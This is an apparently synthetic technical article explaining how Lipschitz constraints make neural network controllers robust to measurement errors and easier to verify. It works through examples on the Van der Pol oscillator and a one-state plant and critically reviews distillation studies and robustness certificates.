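# Lipschitz constraints for robust and verifiable neural network controllers

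## Neural network controllers and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. Many times a second, it receives a measurement of the system's state (a position, a speed, an angle) and returns a control input such as a force, a voltage or a steering command. Engineers train these networks by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or by having them imitate another controller. The trained networks often perform well on average, but a small measurement error may cause a large change in a network's output. The many nonlinear operations inside the network also make it hard to prove that the system will stay safe.

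Engineers can address both difficulties by limiting how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant. One way to get a controller with a small constant is to train a new network to copy an existing controller while keeping the constant small.

### The closed loop

The physical system is called the plant, and its equations of motion describe how its state changes. The controller, or policy, is the function that maps the measured state to a control input. Together they form the closed loop, in which the controller computes an input, the input changes the state, and the controller receives the new state at the next step.

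The Van der Pol oscillator is a small plant on which researchers often try out controllers. Its state has two numbers, s₁ and s₂, which one can think of as a position and a speed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, a method that blends several controllers and copies the blend into one network, used this version:

s₁(t+1) = s₁(t) + 0.05·s₂(t)

s₂(t+1) = s₂(t) + 0.05·[(1 − s₁(t)²)·s₂(t) − s₁(t) + u(t)] + ω(t)

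The factor 0.05 is the sampling period, the time between two control steps. The control input u must lie between −20 and 20. The safe region is the square in which s₁ and s₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The loop may start anywhere in that square, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Without control, the oscillator settles into a cycle that runs outside the square.

At the state (1, 0.5), the linear controller u = −3s₁ − 4s₂ returns u = −5. If ω is zero, the next state is (1.025, 0.2), so the speed drops from 0.5 to 0.2, as it should.

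Two kinds of error enter this loop at different places. The term ω is an outside disturbance, a random push between −0.05 and 0.05 that acts on the plant. At its largest, it has the same effect as a control input that is off by 1 for one step. A measurement error δ acts on the controller's input, so when the plant is in state s, the controller receives s + δ and computes the control input for that state instead. *FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), a course from Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, teaches the same distinction between load disturbances, which drive the system away from the desired state, and measurement noise, which corrupts the information about it. The measurement error δ may be random noise, or an attacker may choose it to do as much harm as possible.

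Suppose both readings in the example are too high by 0.1. The controller receives (1.1, 0.6) and returns −5.7 instead of −5. The output error is 0.7, seven times the error in each reading.

### The Lipschitz constant

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of any line that joins two points on its graph:

L = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y| over all pairs x ≠ y

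If the function is smooth, L is also the largest absolute value of its derivative. A controller u = −3s₁ has L = 3, so an error of 0.1 in s₁ changes its output by at most 0.3. Engineers describe such linear controllers by their gain, and MIT's *Dynamic System Modeling and Control Design* teaches that high gains can increase sensitivity to noise. The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to functions whose slope varies.

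A network's Lipschitz constant can depend on the region of inputs considered. Take a network with a single neuron, u = −20·tanh(5s₁), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope is steepest at s₁ = 0, where it has size 100, so the global Lipschitz constant, which covers all possible inputs, is 100. Between s₁ = 1 and s₁ = 2 the size of the slope stays below 0.02, so the local Lipschitz constant over that interval is less than 0.02. Some functions, such as the oscillator's own term (1 − s₁²)·s₂, have only local constants because they get steeper without limit as the state grows. For a controller of the oscillator, the natural region is the safe square plus a margin as wide as the largest measurement error, because a faulty reading can lie outside the square even when the true state is inside.

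With several inputs and outputs, a norm (a measure of a vector's size) replaces the absolute value. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the local constant over a region as the largest ratio of output change to input change, where the two changes may be measured with different norms. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the global constant in the same way, also allowing different norms for the input and output.

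The choice of norm changes the number. For the linear controller u = −3s₁ − 4s₂ it gives three different constants:

| Size of the measurement error | Name of the norm | Lipschitz constant | Worst error of size 0.1 | Change in u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any one reading | maximum norm | 7 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Straight-line length | Euclidean norm | 5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| Sum of the errors in all readings | 1-norm | 4 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 |

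None of the three norms is more correct than the others. If each sensor has its own tolerance, the maximum norm fits best, and a Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm would understate the effect of two simultaneous errors of 0.1.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the controller's inputs and outputs. Suppose the controller is u = −3s₁ − 4s₂, where s₁ is a position in metres and s₂ is a speed in metres per second. If an engineer switches the speed to centimetres per second, the same controller becomes u = −3s₁ − 0.04s₂, and its Euclidean constant falls from 5 to about 3 although its behaviour is unchanged. Output scaling has a similar effect. If a network produces values between −1 and 1 that are then multiplied by 20, the network's constant is one twentieth of the complete controller's. Lipschitz constants are therefore comparable between two controllers of the same plant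 when the norms and scaling are the same, but comparisons between different plants mean little.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can even approximate the constant well for the maximum norm or the 1-norm. Practical methods therefore approach the constant from below or above. Taking the steepest slope found at many sample points gives a number that is at most the true constant, since a steeper spot may lie between the samples. A Lipschitz bound is a number that the true constant cannot exceed, and only a bound can support a safety argument.

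Papers on learned controllers often report an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant but call it the Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues, for instance, calculate their bound by multiplying together one number per layer. The true constants of their networks may be much smaller, and a network with a smaller bound than another does not necessarily have a smaller constant.

### Teacher, student and distillation

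Distillation means training one network on the outputs of another controller. The existing controller is the teacher and the new network is the student. The procedure is simple: sample many states, ask the teacher for its control input at each, and adjust the student's weights until its outputs agree. Agreement usually means a small average of the squared difference,

average over sampled states s of (student(s) − teacher(s))²

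This is called direct distillation when the training objective has no other term. The teacher can be a neural network, a classical controller derived from the equations of motion, or a weighted combination of several controllers. Distillation also does not require knowing how the teacher was made. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2019), Fan, Huang and colleagues assumed no access to the teacher's original training data and only queried its outputs.

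Copying a controller that already works is useful because the student can have properties that the teacher lacks, above all a small Lipschitz constant. However, a small constant makes the student less accurate wherever the teacher is steep. Suppose the teacher's output changes by 10 between two states 0.1 apart. A student with a Lipschitz constant of 20 can change by at most 2 over that distance, so it must differ from the teacher by at least 4 at one of the two states. Whether that error harms the closed loop depends on the plant, since a sharp switch in the teacher may be essential to avoid a collision or may be an accident of training.

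### Three measures of success

The student's closeness to the teacher matters only as a means to good closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues define three quantities to assess this performance.

The *safe control rate* is the share of initial states from which the closed loop stays in the safe region. It measures safety when there is no measurement error, and robustness when there is random or adversarial error. A controller can be safe without being robust. For the oscillator, the control input does not appear in the equation for s₁, so a start such as (1.99, 1) leaves the square at the first step under any controller. Such starts make up 1.25% of the square, which limits the rate to 98.75%. The true maximum is slightly lower, because from some other states near the edge the system is moving too fast for any controller to keep it inside. An estimate of 98.8%, or 494 safe runs out of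 500, is therefore about as high as any controller can be expected to score.

*Control energy* is the sum of the absolute control inputs over an episode, averaged over the initial states from which the controller stays safe. For the oscillator it can be at most 100 × 20 = 2,000. The sum is not a physical energy, but it does show whether a controller wastes effort by reacting to noise. Because the average leaves out the initial states where a controller fails, which are often the difficult ones, energy figures are hard to compare between controllers with very different safe control rates.

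*Verifiability* concerns whether a program called a verifier can prove a property of the closed loop from its equations. Wang and colleagues measure it by the verifier's computation time, but times can mislead unless one first checks that the verifier finished with a proof. When Fan and colleagues ran the tool Verisig on a small test system, it took 11.5 seconds for a controller with a Lipschitz bound of 11.3 and only 3 seconds for one with a bound of 400. Neither run ended in a proof, and the second was shorter because the tool's approximation errors grew too large after 5 control steps instead of 22.

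### Why many simulations are not a proof

The published safe control rates are mostly estimates. Wang and colleagues simulated the loop from 500 random initial states per plant, partly because the verifiers of the time could not accurately compute the rate under measurement errors in reasonable time. Each simulation covers one start and one sequence of disturbances for a finite number of steps, but the safe square contains infinitely many starts. Random sampling also doesn't account for an attacker, who would not choose at random. Even without an attacker, if 0.6% of all starts were unsafe, a sample of 500 would show no failure about one time in twenty.

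Simulation remains useful for finding failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) describes methods that search for disturbances that make a system fail, or that estimate the probability of failure, and notes that systems are often too complex to verify formally. A failed run proves that the system can fail, but a successful run doesn't rule out failure from any other initial state.

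To prove a closed loop safe, a verifier bounds its reachable set, which is the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time, starting from a given set. The exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation stays inside the safe region at every computed step, so does every trajectory, which proves the loop safe for those steps. If it extends outside the safe region, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may be unsafe or the approximation may be too coarse.

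Proving safety for all time requires an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, under any disturbance within the assumed limits. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that one step from any state in it ends in the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step. If the set also lies inside the safe region, the system stays safe forever from any starting state in it. A safety proof, with or without a time limit, holds only for the equations and error limits used in it, so it gives no guarantee for a real machine that departs from them.

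Fan and colleagues describe a neural network controller that worked in simulation but could not be verified. From randomly chosen starts, it steered a simulated car along a corridor, past an obstacle and into a target area. The network had a Lipschitz bound of 244.3, and the verifier ReachNN ran for 13 hours before returning "Unknown", because the over-approximation had grown into the forbidden area by the 15th of 40 steps. The controller may well have been safe, but this result could not confirm it. The researchers then distilled the network into a student with a bound of 13.1, for which ReachNN completed the proof in 4,657 seconds (about 78 minutes).

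### The order of work

The methods differ in detail, but most of the work fits one sequence:

1. Choose the teacher, and the states on which the student is to copy it.
2. Set a target for the Lipschitz constant, in a norm and units that fit the expected measurement errors.
3. Train the student to match the teacher while keeping to the target.
4. Compute a Lipschitz bound for the finished network.
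5. Attack the closed loop in simulation with harmful measurement errors, and record the safe control rate and the control energy.
6. Verify the closed loop, with reachable sets, an invariant set or another form of proof.
7. If a step fails, change the target, the teacher or the training, and train again.

Some methods merge steps 2 to 4 by building the limit into the network's layers. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses such networks for both the controller and a Lyapunov function, a function of the state whose decrease along every trajectory proves stability. A separate verification still follows. One can also use the bound from step 4 directly in a stability test, which takes little computation even for very deep networks. However, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback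 Systems*, point out that a single global number discards information about how the plant and the network interact, so the test may fail on a stable loop.

Step 2 involves guesswork, because nobody knows in advance how small the constant has to be. Fan and colleagues tried two targets for the car. With a target of 100, the student had a bound of 100, and ReachNN failed again, at step 34. With a target of zero, which no useful controller can meet, training stopped at a bound of 13.1, and the proof succeeded for that student.

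## Why a Lipschitz bound limits the effect of measurement errors, and when it does not

If a measurement is wrong by at most e and the controller has Lipschitz constant L, the control input is wrong by at most L·e. This follows from the definition and holds for both random errors and errors chosen by an attacker. The effect of the input error on the plant is harder to determine. A feedback controller must react to the measured state to correct it, so it also reacts to measurement errors. Lowering L weakens both reactions, and if the plant is unstable without control, too low a limit on L prevents the controller from stabilizing it even with perfect measurements.

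### One step

In the oscillator example, errors of 0.1 in both readings change the output of the linear controller (L = 7) by at most 0.7. At its largest, the random push ω has the same effect as an error of 1 in the control input, so in a single step the measurement error has a smaller effect than a disturbance the loop must already withstand. The two effects would be equal at L = 10. This kind of calculation gives a first target for L.

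An attacker who knows the controller can search for the measurement error that changes its output most. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) points out that this search amounts to calculating the local Lipschitz constant, so a bound on the constant limits how much any such attack can change the output. However, the error that changes the output most in one step does not always do the most harm over many steps.

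### Many steps

To see how errors build up, compare two runs of the same loop from the same initial state, one with correct measurements and one with errors of size at most e. Let D(t) be the distance between their states at step t. Suppose the plant's next state changes by at most L_x times a change in the current state plus L_u times a change in the control input. The controller's two inputs are at most D(t) + e apart, so its outputs differ by at most L·(D(t) + e). This gives

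D(t+1) ≤ L_x·D(t) + L_u·L·(D(t) + e) = g·D(t) + L_u·L·e, where g = L_x + L_u·L

Since D(0) = 0, after T steps

D(T) ≤ L_u·L·e·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1))

The sum stays bounded however long the loop runs if g is below 1, but the bound grows exponentially if g is above 1. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) uses the same growth factor in the form L_p·(1 + L), where the single constant L_p covers the plant's response to both state and control input.

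Because g rises with L, a smaller L always gives a smaller bound. But the bound uses only the sizes of the changes, not their signs, so it counts the controller's response to a deviation as adding to it, whereas a working feedback controller reduces the deviation.

### A plant with one state

The difference is easy to see on a plant with a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −k·(x(t) + δ(t))

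Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step. The controller's Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting the control input gives

x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)·x(t) − k·δ(t)

Deviations die out only if 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable only for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Each measurement error adds at most k·e to the state, and the loop then multiplies this contribution by 1.2 − k at every later step. Adding up all contributions gives the worst long-run state error:

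k·e / (1 − |1.2 − k|)

The table shows this worst case for four controllers, along with the effects of a constant sensor offset of size e and of independent random errors with standard deviation σ.

| k (= L) | 1.2 − k | Worst state error | State error from a constant offset | Standard deviation from random errors | g = 1.2 + k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3e | 3e | 0.69σ | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4e | 1.4e | 0.81σ | 1.9 |
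| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2e | 1.2e | 1.2σ | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 10e | 1.1e | 3.3σ | 3.2 |

With k = 0.3, each measurement error changes the control input only slightly, but 90% of any deviation remains after one step, so the effects of the errors accumulate. With k = 2, the controller overcorrects and the state changes sign at every step. An attacker who also switches the sign of the error at every step drives the state to a magnitude of 10e, while a constant offset moves it by only 1.1e. Both attacks change the control input by 2e at each step, so they look the same in a single-step analysis.

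The controller most robust to worst-case errors has k = 1.2, six times the smallest stable value. For independent random errors the best k is about 0.37, because a slow loop averages over many errors that partly cancel. But a slow loop is worse at rejecting outside disturbances. A constant push of size w leaves the state off by 10w at k = 0.3 and by only w at k = 1.2. The best Lipschitz constant therefore depends on which errors and disturbances the engineer expects, and it is rarely the smallest one that keeps the loop stable.

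An unstable plant also imposes a lower bound on L, whatever the controller. If a controller for this plant, linear or not, has a Lipschitz constant below 0.2, two states at a distance d receive control inputs less than 0.2d apart, so the next states are more than 1.2d − 0.2d = d apart. Every interval of states is therefore mapped to a longer one, and no interval can be invariant. For a plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), the same argument gives a lower bound of (|a| − 1)/|b|. For the Van der Pol oscillator, linearising the equations around the origin shows that a smooth controller needs a slope of at least about 1.05 there, in the Euclidean norm, to bring the system to rest.

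The many-step bound reflects none of this. For the one-state plant, L_x is 1.2 and L_u is 1, so g = 1.2 + k exceeds 1 for every k. At k = 1.2 the bound allows a state error of about 5,400e after ten steps, although the true error never exceeds 1.2e.

A better bound treats the plant and controller as one function. Let q be the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop map, which takes the current state to the next one when the measurements are correct. The recursion becomes D(t+1) ≤ q·D(t) + L_u·L·e, and if q is below 1,

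D(t) ≤ L_u·L·e / (1 − q) at all times

For the one-state plant, q is |1.2 − k|, so the formula gives the exact worst case. A smaller L reduces the numerator but may bring q closer to 1.

However, q depends on the norm, and a stable loop can have q above 1. Near the origin, the oscillator under u = −3s₁ − 4s₂ has q ≈ 1.04 in the Euclidean norm, even though deviations shrink by about 7% per step in the long run. Some norm that weights position and speed differently would give q below 1, but one has to find it.

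### Guarantees for a student that copies an expert

The analysis so far takes the controller as given. When a student controller is trained to copy a teacher, the limit on L also affects how well it can do so. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) gives guarantees that account for both effects. The student is trained only on recorded runs of an optimal controller, the expert, without the plant's equations or the cost that the expert minimises. Training minimises the average copying error while keeping the student's Lipschitz constant at or below L.

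The guarantees need several assumptions. The plant must stay at the origin when the control input is zero, its next state must be Lipschitz in both state and control input, and some Lipschitz controller must be able to bring it to the origin exponentially fast. The cost per step must be smooth, strongly convex (curving upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function), and zero only at the origin with zero control input. The expert minimises the discounted sum of these costs, weighting the cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The expert's total cost from a state x must lie between two multiples of ‖x‖² that are close together.

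The stability result rests on a simple sum. Let m be the student's largest copying error within a ball of radius r around the origin. The student's control input then differs from what the expert would have chosen for the true state by at most L·e + m, where L·e comes from the measurement and m from imperfect copying. If the expert's loop reduces the distance to the origin to at most a fraction ρ of its value at each step, the student's loop stays in the ball as long as

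L_u·(L·e + m) ≤ (1 − ρ)·r

In the long run, the state comes within L_u·(L·e + m)/(1 − ρ) of the origin. Lowering L reduces L·e, but m rises once L is below the expert's Lipschitz constant.

For the one-state plant, this condition recovers the lower limit on the gain. With u = −1.2x as the expert, ρ is 0. On the interval from −1 to 1, a student u = −kx with k below 1.2 has m = 1.2 − k. The condition is then k·e + 1.2 − k ≤ 1, or k ≥ 0.2/(1 − e). The lower limit is 0.2 without measurement errors and about 0.22 with errors of 0.1.

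The value of m also depends on the demonstrations. At a state whose nearest recorded state is a distance d away, the student's copying error is at most (L + L*)·d plus its largest error on the recorded states, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. A larger L lets the student fit the recorded states more closely but allows larger errors between them. Al Makdah and colleagues derive from this a probability that m stays small, which increases with the number of recorded runs.

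They then bound two costs. The regret R is the extra cost of the student over the expert when all measurements are correct. The sensitivity S is the increase in the student's own cost when measurement errors are present. Both refer to the worst initial state in the ball:

R ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [A₁·r·√(1 + max(L, L*)²)·m + ½·A₂·m²]

S ≤ λ/(1 − γ) · [B₁·r·L·√(1 + L²)·e + ½·B₂·L²·e²]

Here λ measures the curvature of the cost, and the factors A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ depend on the plant and on how fast the loop settles. The formula for S follows the proof in the appendix. The theorem as printed has an additional factor L, which would give a stronger guarantee than the proof supports when L is below 1.

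If B₁ and B₂ are held fixed, the two bounds suggest a trade-off in which tightening L raises the bound on R through m and lowers the bound on S. But B₁ and B₂ can become large near the floor of an unstable plant, where the loop settles very slowly.

### Is there always a trade-off?

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the trade-off on two simulated plants. Each student was a set of output values at sampled states, with a limit on the difference between neighbouring values, rather than a neural network. The first plant was a vehicle that had to follow a path on a plane, with a linear-quadratic regulator (the optimal linear controller for a quadratic cost) as the expert. The expert's Lipschitz constant was 0.51. A student with a limit of 1 copied it exactly, while a student with a limit of 0.1 followed the path less well. With measurement errors of up to 0.5, the expert and its exact copy performed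 worse, but the student with the limit of 0.1 did about as well as before. R fell and S rose as the limit increased towards 0.51. Above 0.51 the limit no longer had any effect, so R and S stayed the same.

The other plant was a two-wheeled robot that had to bring a point on its body to the origin. The expert's Lipschitz constant was 16.65, and the students' limits were 50 and 0.5. Again, the student with the looser limit reproduced the expert's path and was affected as the expert was by measurement errors of up to 0.7 in position and one degree in orientation. These errors hardly changed the other student's path.

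The experiments don't support the researchers' general conclusion that better performance without measurement errors can come only at the expense of robustness. Neither plant is truly unstable. Without control, the vehicle drifts at constant speed and the robot stands still. Arbitrarily small gains can stabilise the vehicle, so the vehicle experiment can't reveal a floor on the gain. On the one-state plant above, raising k from 0.3 to 1.2 makes the loop settle faster when there are no measurement errors and reduces the worst state error from 3e to 1.2e, so performance and robustness improve together.

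The definition of S also favours weak controllers, because it compares each student with its own performance under correct measurements. A controller that always returns zero has S = 0, however badly the plant behaves. The total cost under measurement errors would be a fairer measure.

The stability guarantee also does not cover the vehicle experiment. The theorem requires the expert's cost to lie between two multiples of ‖x‖² that differ by less than 0.1, but solving the experiment's control problem with the published weights gives multiples of about 0.37 and 0.78. The controllers still worked, as controllers often do when a sufficient condition for stability is not met.

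The performance lost by making a controller robust depends on the plant. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on this loss for linear plants under adversarial disturbances. The loss is small if the controller can steer the state about equally well in every direction, and large if the disturbance acts strongly on some direction of the closed loop. An earlier version, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), quantifies the first case with an upper bound inversely proportional to a measure of how easily the controller can steer the state in the hardest direction.

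Experiments with neural networks show that a Lipschitz bound can be too low for robustness as well as for performance. Barbara and colleagues built the bound into the layers of their networks and trained them by reinforcement learning, rather than by copying a teacher, to swing up and balance a pendulum, an unstable task. Without errors, a network with a bound of 4 scored −157, close to the −153 of an unconstrained network (higher is better). With a delay of 0.1 seconds, or under an attack of size 0.11, the constrained network could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not. Smaller bounds generally gave more robust controllers, but at a bound of 3 the closed loop performed worse. The best controller for this task switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right, and the researchers suspect that a network with such a low bound cannot approximate it closely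 enough.

A similar turning point appeared in the video game Pong, where the network receives images of the screen. An attack of size 19.5 on the images was enough to make the unconstrained network lose. The required size rose to 43 for a Lipschitz bound of 100, to 99 for a bound of 20 and to more than 200 for a bound of 10, then fell to 183 for a bound of 5. The final drop is weak evidence of a turning point, since the networks with a bound of 5 may not have finished training. In *Cocktail*, too, one expert had a low Lipschitz constant but was less safe.

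### A certificate for the loss of reward

Reinforcement learning judges a controller by its return, the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove a bound on how much return measurement errors can cost. For a controller whose output is not random, it reads

loss of return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)) · L·e

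Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and L_P bounds how fast the next-state probabilities change with the current state and control input.

The proof first bounds the effect of a single faulty control input. This input differs from the correct one by at most L·e, so it changes the immediate reward by at most L_r·L·e and the probabilities of the next states by at most L_P·L·e. Discounted future reward is at most R_max/(1 − γ), so the change in probabilities reduces it by at most γ·L_P·L·e·R_max/(1 − γ). Faulty inputs can occur at every step, which multiplies the sum of the two reward bounds by 1/(1 − γ).

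Because this factor enters twice, the bound is very loose for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, both environment constants equal to 1, L = 1 and e = 0.01, it comes to

100 · (1 + 99) · 0.01 = 100

A controller that collects the maximum reward at every step has a return of 100, so the certificate does not rule out losing all of it. The certificate guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum return only if L·e is 0.001 or less. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the task much shorter, the original numbers give a possible loss of up to 1 out of a maximum return of 10.

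Other certificates of this type have similar constants. For example, *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) considers controllers that choose their control input at random, and bounds the loss in terms of how much the error changes the probability of each input. Its constant is about 14,000 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, compared with 10,000 in the example above.

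### Can the assumption hold for deterministic plants?

Besides being loose, the certificate relies on an assumption that rules out nearly all deterministic plants. Wu and colleagues measure the change in next-state probabilities by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They assume that this distance is at most L_P times the difference in state and control input. If the plant is deterministic, the next state is a single point, and two different points have a total variation of 1 however close they are. Because the difference in state and control input can be arbitrarily small, no finite L_P satisfies the assumption unless the next state is the same for every state and control input.

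Maran, Metelli and Restelli (*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, 2022) had already warned that assumptions based on total variation fail for deterministic environments with continuous states. Wu and colleagues draw on this work and avoid total variation when they compare two deterministic controllers, but they still use it for the plant.

Randomness in the plant can make the certificate usable again. The proof compares two control inputs at the same state, so random disturbances only need to enter where the control input does. In the oscillator, a change in u shifts the next speed by 0.05 times that change. If ω is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, the two distributions of the next speed differ by 0.5 times the change in u, which gives L_P = 0.5 for the control input. With a reward of 1 for every step in the safe square and a discount factor of 0.99,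 the bound is 4,950·L·e. This bound is informative only if L·e is below 0.02. For the linear controller with L = 7, measurement errors must therefore be below 0.003.

For deterministic plants, one can replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which between two point masses is the distance between the points. The growth factor of the many-step bound then reappears. Maran and colleagues explain that the known guarantee that the return is Lipschitz in the state and control input requires γ·L_p·(1 + L) to be below 1, a condition they call "very demanding and often unrealistic". With γ = 0.99, L_p = 1 and L = 1, the product is 1.98.

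They also give an example in which the return has no Lipschitz bound when the discount factor is too high. The state lies between −1 and 1, grows by 15% per step until it reaches the edge, and is itself the reward. With a discount factor of 0.75, the return changes by at most 7.27 times the change in the initial state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state grows faster than discounting shrinks the rewards, and the return's slope at zero is infinite, so an arbitrarily small shift in the initial state can have a disproportionate effect on the return.

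A weaker guarantee holds for every Lipschitz plant and controller with bounded states and control inputs. Maran and colleagues prove that the return changes by at most a constant times d^p, where d is the change in state and control input and p is smaller than −ln γ / ln(L_p·(1 + L)) whenever that ratio is below 1. For γ = 0.99 and L_p = L = 1, p must be below 0.0145. Reducing d from 1 to 0.01 then lowers d^p by only about 6%, so the guarantee has little practical use in this case.

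A bound based on the closed-loop map avoids these difficulties when q is below 1. On the one-state plant with k = 1.2 and e = 0.01, the state stays within 0.012 of where it would have been with correct measurements. If the reward depends only on the state, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the total loss at a discount factor of 0.99 is at most 1.2, compared with a maximum return of 100. This bound requires knowledge of the plant, whereas the general certificates use only a few constants.

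### How much the limit helped in experiments

Wu and colleagues also tested students on four simulated plants, which were three walking or hopping robots (Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid) and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole). These results do not depend on the certificate. For each plant, the researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 runs and used 70% of the data to train the students. One student learned by direct distillation. Another had a target for its Lipschitz bound, enforced through weight normalisation, which is covered in the section on training.

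They tested the students with random errors and two attacks. One attack uses a network trained to change the student's output as much as possible at each step. The other, Robust Sarsa, estimates future reward and looks for errors that reduce it. The table shows average rewards over 300 episodes, with the direct student first and the Lipschitz-limited student second. The last column is for whichever kind of error did the most harm.

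| Plant | Error size | Target bound | No errors | Random errors | Worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 50 | 3340 / 3330 | 2087 / 2647 | 889 / 1094 |
| Walker2D | 0.03 | 30 | 4378 / 4370 | 4370 / 4368 | 1394 / 2268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5 | 5399 / 5313 | 5244 / 5313 | 2348 / 3548 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 10 | 483 / 473 | 480 / 474 | 186 / 207 |

The Lipschitz limit reduced the reward without errors by at most about 2%. Under the worst errors, it raised the reward by about 50% to 60% for Walker2D and Humanoid, but only by 23% for Hopper and 11% for CartPole. Students with the limit still lost between a third and two thirds of their reward under these errors. Random errors did little harm except on Hopper, so on the other three plants the limit mattered mainly against attacks. A student trained with adversarial smoothing, which penalises output changes under attack, did about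 as badly as the direct student under the worst errors on all four plants.

Under attack, the rewards on Walker2D had standard deviations of about 1,600, and each result comes from only four training runs, so the smaller differences between these averages may not be reliable. The certificate gives no useful guarantee here. For CartPole, where the student chooses at random between two actions, the theorem needs no assumption about the plant, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its bound is 200 times the maximum return.

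CartPole is also the only plant on which Robust Sarsa, which looks ahead, did more harm than the attack that maximises the change in output at each single step. The limited student's average reward there was 207 under Robust Sarsa and 301 under the single-step attack, so looking ahead made the attack stronger, as with the alternating errors on the one-state plant. On the three robots, the single-step attack did more harm. On Hopper, for example, the limited student's reward was 1094 under that attack and 2379 under Robust Sarsa.

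## Computing a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant

If a bound on L is twice the true constant, the guaranteed limit on the output error, L·e, is also twice as large as necessary. Tighter bounds usually take more computing time. The methods below run roughly from fastest to slowest, and a two-neuron network that computes |x| illustrates how much each one overestimates L.

### Multiplying the layers

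Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Common activation functions are tanh, the sigmoid (an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1) and ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

The matrix stretches a change in the input by at most its norm ‖W‖, which for the Euclidean norm is the spectral norm. The activation function then multiplies the change by at most its steepest slope c, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Since the output of each layer is the input of the next, the factors multiply:

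L ≤ c₁‖W₁‖ · c₂‖W₂‖ · … · cₙ‖Wₙ‖

An output layer without an activation function has c = 1. The bound holds for all inputs and takes one matrix norm per layer.

The absolute value function shows how loose the product of the layers' norms can be as a bound. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden neurons computes it exactly. The first matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. The maximum norm and the 1-norm also give 2. The product is too large because the two layers' worst cases cannot occur together. The first layer turns any input change d into (d, −d), but the second layer stretches most when both entries change in the same direction.

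The error can grow exponentially with depth. The absolute value of |x| is again |x|, so stacking the construction does not change the function. With ten hidden layers, the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the true constant is still 1.

### Using only the slopes that occur in a region

A tanh neuron reaches its steepest slope only near zero. If its input stays far from zero over the region of interest, a much smaller factor is valid. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use this to compute a local bound for a box of inputs:

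1. From the intervals of the layer's inputs, compute an interval that contains the value entering each activation function.
2. Find the largest slope that any activation function in the layer can have on its interval, and multiply it by ‖W‖.
3. Compute intervals for the layer's outputs, and repeat for the next layer.
4. Multiply the factors of all layers.

The slope of tanh at y is 1 − tanh²(y). If the interval contains zero, the largest slope is 1. Otherwise it occurs at the end of the interval nearest to zero. For the single neuron u = −20·tanh(5s₁), this gives:

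| Region of s₁ | Input of tanh | Largest slope of tanh | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −10 to 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 1 to 10 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 1 to 2 | 5 to 10 | 0.00018 | 0.018 |

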